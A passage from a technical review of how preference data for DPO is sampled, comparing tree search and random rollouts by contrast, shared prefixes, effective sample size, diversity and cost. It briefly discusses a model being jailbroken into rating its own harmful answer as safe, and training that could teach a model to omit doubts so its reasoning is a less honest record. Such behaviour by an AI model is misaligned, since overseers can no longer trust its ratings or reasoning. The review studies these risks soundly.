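As usual in MCTS, a step's value is the average reward of the completions that pass through it. For example, a jailbreak might present a harmful request as fiction, and a refusal earns 1 while detailed harmful help earns −3. If the first reasoning step points out the real purpose of the request, and nine of ten completions then refuse while one helps, the step's value is (9 × 1 − 3)/10 = 0.6. If the first step instead accepts the fictional framing, and five completions refuse while five help, its value is (5 × 1 − 5 × 3)/10 = −1. The step that recognizes the danger gets the higher value, although the model never rates the step itself.

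Zhang and colleagues kept a sibling pair only if the values of its two steps differed by more than a set amount and the value of the chosen step exceeded a minimum. With a suitable minimum, the model doesn't learn to prefer a vague harmful answer to a detailed one just because −1 is higher than −3. They adjusted both thresholds to get the number of pairs they wanted. They trained on the pairs with step-level DPO plus a small fine-tuning term, then repeated the search with the updated model, for three rounds in total.

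The reward is very sensitive to mistakes about safety. If the model rates a detailed harmful answer as safe, the reward rises from −3 to 3, while a one-point mistake about helpfulness changes it by only 0.5. A jailbreak that gets the model to write a harmful answer may also get it to rate that answer as safe. Zhang and colleagues have the model reason before rating, but they report no check of the ratings against human labels.

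The method worked well nonetheless. The table shows the results for the Llama model on StrongReject, which measures resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1, on AlpacaEval 2, and on GSM8K:

| Model | StrongReject | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| After fine-tuning on the format | 0.65 | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| After one round of search and DPO | 0.70 | 34.5% | 86.8% |
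| After two rounds | 0.80 | 36.2% | 87.3% |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% | 87.6% |

The Qwen model's StrongReject score rose from 0.38 to 0.85, and three quarters of that gain came from the initial fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored the StrongReject responses, so the models did not just learn to satisfy their own ratings, which must have contained useful information about safety.

It is less clear how much the tree search contributed. The closest alternative in the study, Self-Rewarding, also has a model generate and rate its own responses for iterative DPO. It scored only 0.46 on StrongReject with the Llama model. But that version had neither the reasoning format nor the fine-tuning on GPT-4o's examples, and the fine-tuning alone reached 0.65.

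One ablation compared training on single steps with training on complete trajectories, using the same number of examples. After one round, step-level DPO scored 0.70 on StrongReject and full-trajectory DPO 0.67. Both sets of pairs came from the same search trees, so the experiment tests the form of the pairs but does not test whether the search was necessary. A run with random rollouts from the same fine-tuned model, rated in the same way, would have tested that.

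Fresh data made a larger difference than the form of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues got a score of 0.88 when they spread the prompts over three rounds and updated the model between rounds, compared with 0.73 when they used all the prompts in a single round.

### Judging the reasoning itself

STAIR rates only the final answer, so a step earns credit if good answers tend to follow it, even if the step itself makes no sense. The ticket solution with two mistakes that cancel out would get full credit.

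Having a judge read the reasoning does not necessarily solve this. *BiasScope* (2026) lists "fallacy-oversight bias" among the known weaknesses of judges, meaning they focus on whether the conclusion is correct and overlook logical errors in the reasoning. It does not report how often this happens. A judge with this bias would approve the faulty ticket solution just as a verifier does, and would use more compute.

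Cao and colleagues got more encouraging results when they had people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how logically a model's tool calls followed from one another. The judge's ratings agreed well with the human average (weighted κ = 0.86). However, this figure comes from only 30 trajectories, and the judge could see a reference trajectory. Recognizing a sensible order of tool calls is also easier than finding a subtle error in a proof.

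If judges favor a confident tone, DPO on their verdicts may also teach the policy to sound confident. The model could learn to leave out its doubts and failed attempts because a clean account scores better, which would make its written reasoning a less honest record of how it reached the answer. Pombal and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop in which models that judge their own output get better at satisfying their own preferences but not at the task. None of these studies trained a model on judged reasoning and then measured its honesty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

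Scoring steps by the answers they lead to, as STAIR does, puts less direct pressure on how the reasoning sounds. Training then rewards persuasive wording only if it leads to better-rated answers, but it still doesn't correct faulty reasoning that happens to lead to a well-rated answer.

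## How the two kinds of sampling change the dataset

Random rollouts and tree search produce different preference datasets even with the same prompts, policy and scorer. A developer can measure most of the differences before training.

### Contrast

When a verifier marks solutions only as right or wrong, every usable pair of complete solutions has a score gap of 1. The gap varies only when the scores come from a reward model, a judge or estimated step values.

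Siblings usually have less contrast than independent solutions, because they share whatever is good or bad about their prefix. Suppose that the scores for a problem have standard deviation σ, and that ρ is the correlation between the scores of two solutions with a common prefix. The gap between them then has standard deviation

$$\mathrm{SD}(X_1-X_2)=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Independent rollouts have a ρ of 0. Compared with them, the typical gap is 29% smaller when ρ is 0.5 and 68% smaller when ρ is 0.9.

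Developers often require a minimum gap between step values to increase the contrast within each pair, although part of the added contrast is noise. *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (2024) applies the same minimum to pairs of complete solutions from the tree, which may not share any opening steps.

Branching only where siblings' results are likely to differ would be more efficient, but this is hard to predict. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied search trees for agents that answer questions by looking up documents. The trees branch at steps whose text the model had assigned low probability. The correlation between this branching score and how much the siblings' results differed was between −0.05 and 0.11, depending on the setting.

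Contrast can also be estimated without a scorer. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, used the gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses:

$$\left|\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{|y_r|}\right|$$

In the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs with a larger gap by this measure also had a larger gap in GPT-4's scores, even when the reference model favored the wrong response. With Llama-3-8B as the reference, a threshold of 1 kept 57% of the pairs and a threshold of 2 kept 31%. For sibling pairs, it makes sense to apply the formula to the continuations alone, because if two equally long responses share 90% of their tokens, averaging over the full length makes the gap ten times smaller.

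### Shared prefixes

A shared opening cancels out of the DPO loss, as it did for the two ticket solutions. To see that the cancellation is exact, write the implied reward as a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses have the same first *k* tokens. Up to that point, both sums contain the same tokens after the same text, so their terms are equal. Subtracting one reward from the other leaves only the later terms:

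$$\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)=\beta\sum_{t>k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t>k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})}$$

The loss depends only on this difference, so the prefix terms disappear from the gradient too. Training on two complete responses is therefore equivalent to moving their shared prefix into the prompt and training on the continuations. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to extract structured records from text, derives the same cancellation.

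Variants of the loss can break this cancellation. If a variant divides each log-probability by the response's length, the prefix terms cancel only when the two responses are equally long. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also breaks it by multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a tenth of the prefix terms remains, and training pushes the prefix's probability up.

Cancellation helps because credit and blame go to the step that made the difference. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent must find where in Brooklyn the guest drummer on an album grew up. Three continuations share 1,096 tokens, in which the agent identifies the drummer. Each then runs one more search. One finds the right neighborhood, Williamsburg, and the other two answer Brownsville and Park Slope. Pairing the right answer with a wrong one trains the model on that last search and what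 follows it.

This example comes from reinforcement learning, which is closely related to DPO. *BranPO* shows that the DPO gradient on two continuations of one prefix points in approximately the same direction as its own reinforcement learning update. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar connection to step-level DPO for trees in which every continuation either succeeds or fails.

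The drawback is that the model learns nothing directly about the prefix. If the prefix contains a step that the policy gets right one time in ten, a pair that branches later doesn't make that step more likely. A pair that branches earlier can, but only if the search tried an alternative at that point. In the 512 trees Fu and colleagues examined, 81.8% of the internal nodes had only one child, so most steps had no sibling for comparison. Adding a fine-tuning term on the complete chosen response, as Pang and colleagues did, would also train the prefix.

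When two solutions share text after they branch, that text does not cancel in the DPO loss, because it follows different text in each solution. If the solutions differ in one number and then use the same wording, DPO trains on the wording as well as the number. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution. In their two datasets, only 20.0% and 13.4% of the tokens determined whether a record was correct, and the rest were mostly punctuation and field names. Reasoning contains less boilerplate, but siblings that carry out the same steps with different numbers have the same problem.

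Very similar continuations can also cause likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this can happen with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Their analysis attributes the effect to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses, which they measure with the CHES score:

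$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here *H_c* and *H_r* are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings (its internal vectors) over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means the responses are more similar. CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared tokens did not, so the amount of text two siblings share is a poor guide to whether training on them is risky.

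Random rollouts can also share prefixes. *LEAF* (2026), a method for models that process speech, samples independent responses and groups those that begin with the same tokens into a tree. This takes no extra sampling, so a developer could check existing rollouts for sibling pairs before running a search. However, independent solutions probably rarely share long prefixes.

### Why pairs from one tree are not independent

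Pairs from the same tree come from the same problem, have text in common and often depend on the same completions for their step values. Statisticians have a similar problem when a survey interviews several people from each household. They correct for it with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*n* is the total number of pairs, *m* is the number from each tree, and ρ is now the correlation between two pairs from the same tree. If 16 pairs come from one tree and ρ is 0.5, they count as 16/8.5, or about 1.9 independent pairs. However many pairs a tree provides, they count as at most 1/ρ independent pairs, which is two in this example.

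The number of trees therefore matters more than the number of pairs. The table shows the effective size of a dataset with 1,600 pairs:

| Pairs per tree | Trees | Effective pairs, ρ = 0.2 | Effective pairs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,000 | 640 |
| 16 | 100 | 400 | 188 |

Fu and colleagues give a version for groups of unequal size, where *m_c* is the number of trajectories in group *c*, all of which share a prefix:

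$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\left(\sum_c m_c^2/n-1\right)}$$

With a ρ of 0.5, 16 trajectories in four equal groups count as 6.4 independent ones. If one group has 13 and the other three have one each, they count as 2.7. A search that concentrates its trajectories on one branch, as MCTS does, therefore provides less independent information than one that spreads the same number evenly.

In Fu and colleagues' trees, the correlation between the final rewards of trajectories that shared a step rose from 0.39 at the first level to 0.59 at the fourth. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but it makes sense that trajectories with more text in common have more similar results. These correlations are for single trajectories and could differ for preference pairs. Fu and colleagues do not convert them into an effective sample size, partly because the formula assumes that the groups are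 independent.

The effective sample size measures how precisely a dataset estimates an average, such as its share of wrong labels. It is only a rough guide to how much a model can learn, since the model may learn different things from a pair at the root and a pair three steps further down. Random rollouts can also be redundant, since four correct and four incorrect solutions to one problem can form 16 pairs from only eight responses.

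### A theoretical argument for trees

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical result that favors trees despite their smaller effective sample size. They analyzed how uncertain a reward model remains after training on *n* comparisons, with responses sampled either independently or from a tree. In the best case, the tree reduces the uncertainty by a factor of Θ(log *n* / log log *n*) relative to independent sampling, and this factor grows slowly with *n*.

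In the proof, each possible response to a prompt is a point in a network. Two responses are linked if the dataset contains a comparison between them or if the pretrained model already treats them as similar. The reward model can compare two responses that never appeared together only through a chain of links, and each link adds uncertainty. Trees can shorten these chains, because responses in the same subtree are so similar that moving between them adds little uncertainty.

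How much this helps depends on how varied the possible responses are. Suppose that dividing them into *M* clusters leaves an uncertainty within each cluster proportional to *M*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The bounds on the reward model's uncertainty are then as follows, without a factor that is the same across each row:

| Uncertainty within clusters | Independent responses | Tree |
|---|---|---|
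| Substantial | (log *n*)^(1+α) / (*n*^α log log *n*) | (log *n*)^(2α) / *n*^α |
| Negligible | *n*^(−α/(2+α)) | *n*^(−α/(2+α)) (log *n*)^(2α/(2+α)) |

The tree has the better bound in the first row, which Qiu and colleagues associate with varied tasks and limited preference data. Independent responses have the better bound in the second row. The two methods have the same bound for less varied response spaces.

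The advantage in the first row is a factor of (log *n*)^(1−α) / log log *n*, which approaches the headline figure only when α is close to 0. With 20,000 comparisons, the factor is 4.3 for an α near 0, 1.4 for an α of 0.5, and 0.7 for an α of 0.8. A factor below 1 would favor independent responses. These numbers are rough because the notation hides unknown constants. The results are also upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller uncertainty.

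The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The noise in each comparison follows a logistic distribution.
- The reward model combines evidence as well as an ideal statistician would, but only along the best chain of links.
- There are far more possible responses than comparisons.
- Responses in the same subtree are similar, and responses in different subtrees are unrelated.
- The roots of the subtrees are random draws from all possible responses.

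The last assumption is the least realistic for reasoning, because a policy tends to start its solutions in the same few ways. The theorem also covers only trees of a fixed shape, with pairs drawn at random from their leaves, so it does not apply to MCTS, in which scores determine where the tree grows.

In an experiment on GSM8K, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 20,000 pairs of each kind and trained a reward model on each set. They then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy rose from 36% to 51% with the tree-based reward model and to 43% with the other. A DPO run reached 41%, but they don't report one on the tree data.

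They argue in one sentence that the theory carries over to DPO, because DPO directly implements the best solution to the same RLHF problem. This holds in an idealized sense, since both methods fit a reward to the same comparisons. But the theorem is about how well a reward model scores responses outside the dataset. In RLHF, the policy writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them, so better generalization directly improves the training signal. Offline DPO has no such stage. Its implied reward also comes from the policy's own token probabilities, which may generalize differently from a separate reward model. The theorem is a reason to test tree data with DPO, but it doesn't show that the data will help.

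### Diversity

Researchers can measure diversity by counting the distinct final answers to each problem, having a judge sort the solutions by method, or comparing the solutions' embeddings. In a search tree, each shared prefix should be counted only once.

Random rollouts are as diverse as the policy is at the chosen temperature. If the policy solves a problem with algebra 95% of the time, a set of eight rollouts will use only algebra 66% of the time. A tree that branches late is even less diverse, because every solution shares the approach in the prefix. Branching at the root can produce different approaches if the policy generates different first steps. Assigning a strategy to each solution is a more direct way to get variety.

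In *FastMCTS*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) used tree search with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate mathematics solutions for training smaller models. Each time the search expanded a branch, they put a different random set of worked examples before the problem. The search found at least one correct solution for more problems than independent sampling did, which they attribute to the varied examples. Random rollouts could use varied examples too, so this is not an advantage of the tree itself.

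### Problem difficulty

With random rollouts, most pairs come from problems that the policy solves about half the time. A tree search can sample more on hard problems and start from partial solutions that have already led to a correct answer.

*FastMCTS* changes the standard search in two main ways. When nearly all completions from a node succeed or nearly all fail, the search stops descending and samples again from that node. It also keeps the text of every completion, which standard MCTS often discards after scoring. Li and colleagues compared it with independent sampling on two sets of hard problems:

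| Problems | Sampling | Tokens per problem | Correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| English mathematics | Independent | 27,800 | 3.46 |
| English mathematics | *FastMCTS* | 26,200 | 5.88 |
| Chinese high school mathematics | Independent | 18,200 | 8.15 |
| Chinese high school mathematics | *FastMCTS* | 17,400 | 13.70 |

The search found about 70% more correct solutions with slightly fewer tokens, but many of its solutions share prefixes. By the formula for effective sample size, 5.88 solutions to a problem would count as no more than 3.46 independent ones if the correlation between them were just 0.14.

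Tree search also may not find the *first* correct solution any faster than random rollouts. Suppose a problem depends on a first step that the policy samples 10% of the time, after which it reaches the right answer 20% of the time. A complete rollout then succeeds 2% of the time. Until a completion succeeds, every step scores zero, so the scores can't show which first step was right. The search needs about 50 completions on average to get its first success, the same as random rollouts.

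The tree search's advantage begins after its first success, when it can return to the right first step and sample eight more completions. These will include both correct and incorrect ones 83% of the time, compared with 15% for eight more rollouts from the prompt. If a scorer could identify the right first step without completing the solution, the search would also find its first success much sooner, after about ten first steps and five completions.

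Search may also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yin and colleagues tested their best model on MATH with and without MCTS. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 70.8% of the problems at least once with MCTS and 70.2% without it. Given 32 attempts, it solved 82.8% with MCTS and 79.2% without it. They compared results at equal numbers of attempts rather than tokens, so the search may have used more compute.

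A developer can check how sampling has changed the mix of problem difficulty by estimating each problem's solve rate from a separate batch of random rollouts and comparing the distribution before and after pairing. Having a language model rate the difficulty of each prompt takes less compute. Djuhera and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that most prompts in the open DPO datasets were of medium or high difficulty. However, these ratings describe how hard a problem is in general, and it may be much easier or harder for a particular policy.

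### Distance from the policy

Random rollouts at a temperature of 1 are typical of what the policy writes. A tree search also samples its steps from the policy, but the scores determine where it continues, which changes the mix of complete solutions. In the ticket tree, six of the eight iterations went through step A. If the policy chose A and B equally often, A would appear in about half of all random rollouts but in three quarters of the search's completions.

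*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) analyzes this effect in reinforcement learning. The current policy still generates each new continuation, but using earlier results to choose where to expand biases the gradient. DPO is valid for pairs from any source, so it does not have this bias. For pairs of fresh siblings, the search mainly changes which prefixes the model trains on.

The change is larger when the chosen response is the best complete solution from a search. For example, if this solution needs five unusual steps and the policy writes each one correctly 10% of the time, a search with a good scorer and ten candidates at each of these steps can find the solution after sampling 50 steps. Without the search, the policy would write it about once in 100,000 attempts.

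Such a solution can be valuable because random rollouts would almost never find it. But DPO trains on relative changes in probability, so the policy may still be unable to reproduce the solution after training. For example, training might raise the probability of the chosen response from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and cut that of the rejected response to a tenth of its initial value. With a β of 0.5, the pair's weight in the gradient would then fall from 1/2 to 1/11, so the pair would have little further effect even though the policy still rarely writes the chosen solution.

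Sibling pairs suit this situation better. If they raise the probability of each of the five unusual steps from 10% to 50%, the policy will write the whole solution about once in 32 attempts, but this requires a pair at every one of those steps.

Search can be harmful if its solutions depend on help that the policy won't have later, such as worked examples, strategy prompts, or access to a verifier. In Yin and colleagues' search, a wrong final answer triggers a phrase that signals an error, and another model then writes the correction. The policy has no verifier when it solves problems on its own, so training on these solutions may teach it to announce mistakes at arbitrary moments rather than to detect them.

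A simple check is to remove any extra prompts, compute the policy's average log-probability per token for each response, and compare it with the average for ordinary rollouts. Looking at the least probable tokens also helps, because an average over thousands of tokens can hide one decisive step that the policy would almost never take.

Search can also introduce a bias between sibling steps. The trees that Fu and colleagues studied return to a step that was selected for being surprising and sample an alternative without that selection. On a normalized scale, the original steps scored 0.076 lower on average than the fresh alternatives, while two fresh siblings differed by only 0.001.

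In a DPO dataset, this would make the fresh continuation the chosen response more often, and the policy could learn to avoid surprising text in general. Yuan and colleagues may introduce a similar bias, because they compare the original text with the best of eight fresh continuations. Sampling at least two fresh continuations at each branch point and pairing them with each other fixes this.

Fu and colleagues did this by halving the number of branch points rather than adding trajectories. They also rescaled the branching score and corrected the originals' values for how they were selected. Together, the three changes raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.6% on questions that need several searches. Both figures come from reinforcement learning, and each is for the best checkpoint from a single run.

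### Length

For sibling pairs, length differences should be measured on the continuations, because DPO trains only on those. If two siblings share 900 tokens and then continue for 50 and 150 tokens, the complete responses have 950 and 1,050 tokens and easily pass a length filter like the one for LLM-jp-4. But the continuations differ in length by a factor of three, so DPO could still teach the model to prefer short or long text.

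When a tree contains several correct solutions, the developer can also choose among them by length. Yin and colleagues compared the longest and shortest correct paths as chosen responses. After DPO with the longest paths, the model gave no answer to 28.4% of MATH problems, compared with 16.2% with the shortest. On the 60 AIME problems, it gave no answer to 60.0% with the longest paths and 51.7% with the shortest, a difference of five problems.

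### Cost

Eight random rollouts need eight full-length generations and eight judge calls. Completions in a tree are shorter because they reuse a prefix, but there are usually many more of them. A search with five branch points, two siblings at each and eight completions per sibling needs 80 completions. If they start on average halfway through a solution, they use as many tokens as 40 full rollouts.

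If every branch point gives a usable pair, the tree uses the equivalent of eight rollouts per pair, the same as taking one pair from eight random rollouts. But it needs twice as many judge calls per pair, 16 instead of eight. The extra calls hardly matter when a program checks the answers, but calling a large LLM judge may cost more than generating the text.

Shared prefixes can reduce the work of comparing two responses. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, annotators could ignore the text that both responses shared, which cut the average amount they had to read by 21%. An LLM judge still has to process the shared text, but it can often reuse the computation.

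The number of trajectories is a poor measure of how much computation a method uses. Fu and colleagues compared two training runs that both used 22 trajectories per prompt. One processed 568 million tokens in 22.4 hours, and the other processed 680 million in 23.5 hours. Branching earlier requires longer continuations, and these totals count a shared prefix once for every trajectory that contains it. A fair comparison therefore needs the number of generated tokens, the number of judge calls and the computing time.

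### Trade-offs by sampling method

The column for tree search assumes that the developer trains on sibling pairs.

| Property | Random rollouts | Tree search | Assigned strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Grows with the number of rollouts | Usually smaller, since siblings share a prefix | Depends on how well each strategy suits the problem |
| Shared prefix | Usually short | Often long, with no direct training signal | Usually short |
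| Independence | High with one pair per problem | Low within a tree | High with one pair per problem |
| Diversity | Set by the policy and the temperature | Low if branches start late | High if the model follows the strategies |
| Problem difficulty | Mostly problems solved about half the time | More pairs from hard problems after a first success | Similar to rollouts, unless a strategy helps with hard problems |
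| Closeness to the policy | High | High for single steps, often low for whole solutions | Lower once the strategy prompt is gone |
| Length differences | Spread over whole responses | All in the continuations | Vary with the strategy |
| Generation | One full solution per attempt | Shorter completions, but many more of them | One full solution per attempt |
| Judge calls | One per solution | One per completion | One per solution |

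## What direct comparisons have found

Few studies have compared models trained on random rollouts with models trained on data from structured search. In an early experiment by Xie and colleagues, training on tree-search data had no clear advantage in mathematics over training on whole responses.

Three studies from 2025 used newer models. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, compared MCTS with random rollouts on prompts full of formatting rules. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, compared random rollouts, a very small tree search and assigned strategies in mathematics. Li and colleagues trained models on the solutions from their FastMCTS search and on solutions from independent sampling. The three studies held different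 things equal:

| | Kim and colleagues | Dokmeci and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation cost | Unequal, no figures | Unequal by their estimate | About equal in tokens |
| Scorer | Same | Same | Apparently the same |
| Size of the training set | Same | 1,097 to 1,586 pairs | 197,000 against 288,000 solutions |
| DPO on both kinds of data | Yes | Yes | No |

None of them trained with DPO on both kinds of data at equal generation cost.

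### Instruction following with an exact verifier

Kim and colleagues used prompts with several rules that a program can check. One prompt is a request for a study guide on the American Revolution with the eighth sentence in capitals, exactly seven parentheses, a fixed opening sentence and a one-sentence summary at the end. A response's score is the share of the rules it follows, so a response that follows three of four rules scores 0.75. These partial scores let them set the contrast of each pair exactly, which is impossible when a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong.

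They generated about 48,000 prompts with four, five or six rules each and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. For the rollout data, they sampled 64 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. For the search data, they ran MCTS with the PUCT formula to a maximum depth of five. Each expansion added four candidate continuations and completed each one four times.

The verifier's score made up 80% of the reward that guided the search. The other 20% came from the policy's own assessment of whether the text so far matched the requested topic and tone. The labels for the pairs in both datasets, however, came only from the verifier. Each pair from a tree consists of two complete responses that continue from sibling nodes.

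In every comparison, the two datasets had the same number of pairs and distinct prompts, though not necessarily the same prompts, but generating them took different amounts of compute. In MCTS, a single expansion at each of five levels already produces 80 completions, and the policy also has to evaluate its own partial responses. The paper describes MCTS as slower and more compute-intensive but does not measure the difference.

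The test prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of prompts with checkable rules, and from three harder sets of about 500 prompts each, with four, five and six rules per prompt. The tests used different kinds of rules from the training prompts. Each trained model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a response counted as correct only if it followed every rule.

Search data gave a higher IFEval score than random rollouts in 19 of 24 combinations of prompt difficulty and contrast. The average lead was only 0.5 points, but it was larger on the harder tests, at 1.6 points with four rules and 1.0 with five or six. For comparison, DPO on either kind of data raised the score from 71.7% to between 74% and 80%.

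The lead depended strongly on the contrast within the pairs. The table shows the average lead of search over rollouts for training prompts with four or five rules. The gap is the number of additional rules that the chosen response follows:

| Gap | IFEval | Four-rule test | Five-rule test | Six-rule test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rule | +1.5 | +3.2 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| 2 rules | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
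| 3 rules | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Search data had its largest IFEval lead over rollout data, 79.59% to 76.74%, when the chosen response in each pair followed all four rules and the rejected one followed three. When the chosen response followed three rules and the rejected one followed none, rollout data did slightly better, with 80.06% against 79.39%.

Shared prefixes could explain this pattern. Two independent responses that differ by one rule also differ in wording, structure and content, so most of the training signal is unrelated to the rule. Siblings share an opening, so more of the signal falls on the part where one of them broke the rule. When two independent responses differ by three rules, more of the difference between them relates to the rules, so a shared opening helps less.

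The results for training prompts with six rules don't fit this explanation well. Search led on IFEval by an average of 0.3 points at a gap of two rules, 1.1 at three and 0.7 at four. None of the six-rule datasets had a gap of one, where the effect should be strongest.

Another experiment suggests that the pairing matters more than the quality of the chosen responses. For four-rule prompts with a mixture of contrasts, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses alone. Training on search responses gave a lower IFEval score than training on rollout responses (73.3% against 74.8%) but a higher score on the four-rule test (29.7% against 28.2%). With DPO on the full pairs, search scored higher on both, by 1.3 points on IFEval and 2.6 points on the four-rule test. If search's advantage came only from better chosen responses, it should have had a clear lead in fine-tuning too.

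Search data also gave more consistent results across contrasts. For four-rule prompts with a fixed contrast, IFEval scores ranged from 77.9% to 79.9% with search and from 76.7% to 80.1% with rollouts. Kim and colleagues infer that search may be better when correctness is hard to measure, but they did not test this because their verifier was always exact. The result might reverse with an LLM judge, since judges are less reliable when two responses are very similar.

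Their overall conclusion is that the gain from search is too small to justify its complexity in ordinary settings.

### Why the same configuration has different scores

Many configurations appear in more than one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, often with different scores. These are the IFEval results for four-rule prompts when the chosen response followed all four rules:

| Rules followed by the rejected response | Sampling experiment, rollouts | Sampling experiment, search | Contrast experiment, rollouts | Contrast experiment, search |
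|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.24% | 79.48% | 79.24% | 79.48% |
| 2 | 78.86% | 79.68% | 77.44% | 77.76% |
| 3 | 76.74% | 79.59% | 74.09% | 75.65% |

Dataset size is the most likely reason. In the sampling experiment, the two methods had datasets of the same size at each contrast, but that size could differ between contrasts. The contrast experiment required the same size at every contrast, which would have meant cutting every dataset to the size of the smallest.

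The scores support this. For both four-rule and five-rule prompts, the only configuration with identical scores in the two experiments is a fully correct chosen response with a gap of three rules, which is probably the rarest kind of pair. The other 20 IFEval scores are all lower in the contrast experiment, as expected with less data. The paper doesn't give the dataset sizes, so this remains an inference.

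If this is right, the search method's biggest advantage depends partly on having plenty of data. With a gap of one rule, its lead shrinks from 2.9 points in the sampling experiment to 1.6 in the contrast experiment. Dataset size also matters more than the sampling method here, since the smaller dataset lowered the search score by 3.9 points.

For five-rule prompts, Kim and colleagues got more high-contrast pairs from rollouts and more low-contrast pairs from search. Comparing the methods at equal dataset size ignores this difference in yield. The scores could therefore understate the benefit of search for developers who want low-contrast pairs, and of rollouts for those who want high-contrast pairs.

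It is harder to explain why the search configuration in the first row of the table scored differently in an experiment on mixing contrasts. There it scored 78.49% on IFEval instead of 79.48%, and 22.19% on the five-rule test instead of 20.39%. Scores for what looks like the same configuration can therefore differ by one or two points, so an average lead of half a point is difficult to interpret.

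### Effects of contrast and difficulty

High-contrast pairs worked better than low-contrast ones when each type was used alone. In the rollout data for four-rule prompts, Kim and colleagues used chosen responses that followed three rules and varied how many the rejected responses followed. The IFEval score was 79.0% when the rejected response followed no rules, 78.7% when it followed one and 74.6% when it followed two.

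The gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen response. Training on pairs where the chosen response followed three rules and the rejected one followed none gave a score of 79.0%, compared with 79.2% for pairs with four and one. This agrees with Geng and Lambert's experiments but not with those of Pan and colleagues, who found that a better chosen response helped even when the gap stayed the same. The very poor rejected responses did not cause the harm that Xiao and colleagues saw with the worst of 400 samples. A response can break every formatting rule and still be sensible writing, so it need not be an outlier in other ways.

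Replacing some of the worst rejected responses with better ones, to mix contrasts within the dataset, gave inconsistent results. With search data, it raised the IFEval score from 78.5% to 80.0% for four-rule prompts but lowered it from 78.9% to 78.5% for five-rule prompts. The gain is uncertain because it would be only 0.5 points against the 79.48% baseline from the other experiments.

Training on easier prompts generally worked better, even for difficult tests. With rollout data and a gap of three rules, the model scored 14.3% on the six-rule test after training on four-rule prompts and 12.3% after training on six-rule prompts. With search data and the same gap, the scores were 14.4% and 14.5%. But with a gap of two rules, the search score fell from 15.7% to 12.8%, so search does not reliably prevent the drop from training on harder prompts.

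Kim and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 4 to 64, using five-rule prompts. Results improved up to about 32 rollouts and then levelled off or declined, so the researchers suggest that further progress may require search. Their results support this for only one of the two contrasts they tried between chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen response followed four rules and the rejected one followed two, search beat 64 rollouts on all four tests. When the rejected response followed only one rule, search did slightly worse than 64 rollouts on three of the four.

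These experiments use short texts and formatting rules. Following one rule often depends little on following another, whereas an early mistake in a mathematical solution can invalidate every step after it. Branching at the right place might therefore matter more in mathematics, but these results can't show that.

### Small searches and assigned strategies in mathematics

Dokmeci and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with problems derived from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They compared four ways of generating five solutions per problem:

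- **Temperature sampling** uses random rollouts at a temperature of 2, limited to the more probable tokens.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting** asks for separate sections of thinking, reflection and final output, at a temperature of 0.7.
- **Tree search** uses MCTS, also at a temperature of 0.7.
- **Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS)** first asks the model for five possible approaches, each in a sentence or two, and then for a full solution using each approach.

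DTS resembles the assigned strategies of Mohsin and colleagues, but the model generates new approaches for each problem instead of following a fixed list.

The rest of the recipe was the same for all four. Dokmeci and colleagues kept problems with two or three correct solutions out of five, then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring correct solution as the chosen response and the highest-scoring incorrect one as the rejected response. The pairs are complete solutions, so they did not test step-level DPO on siblings.

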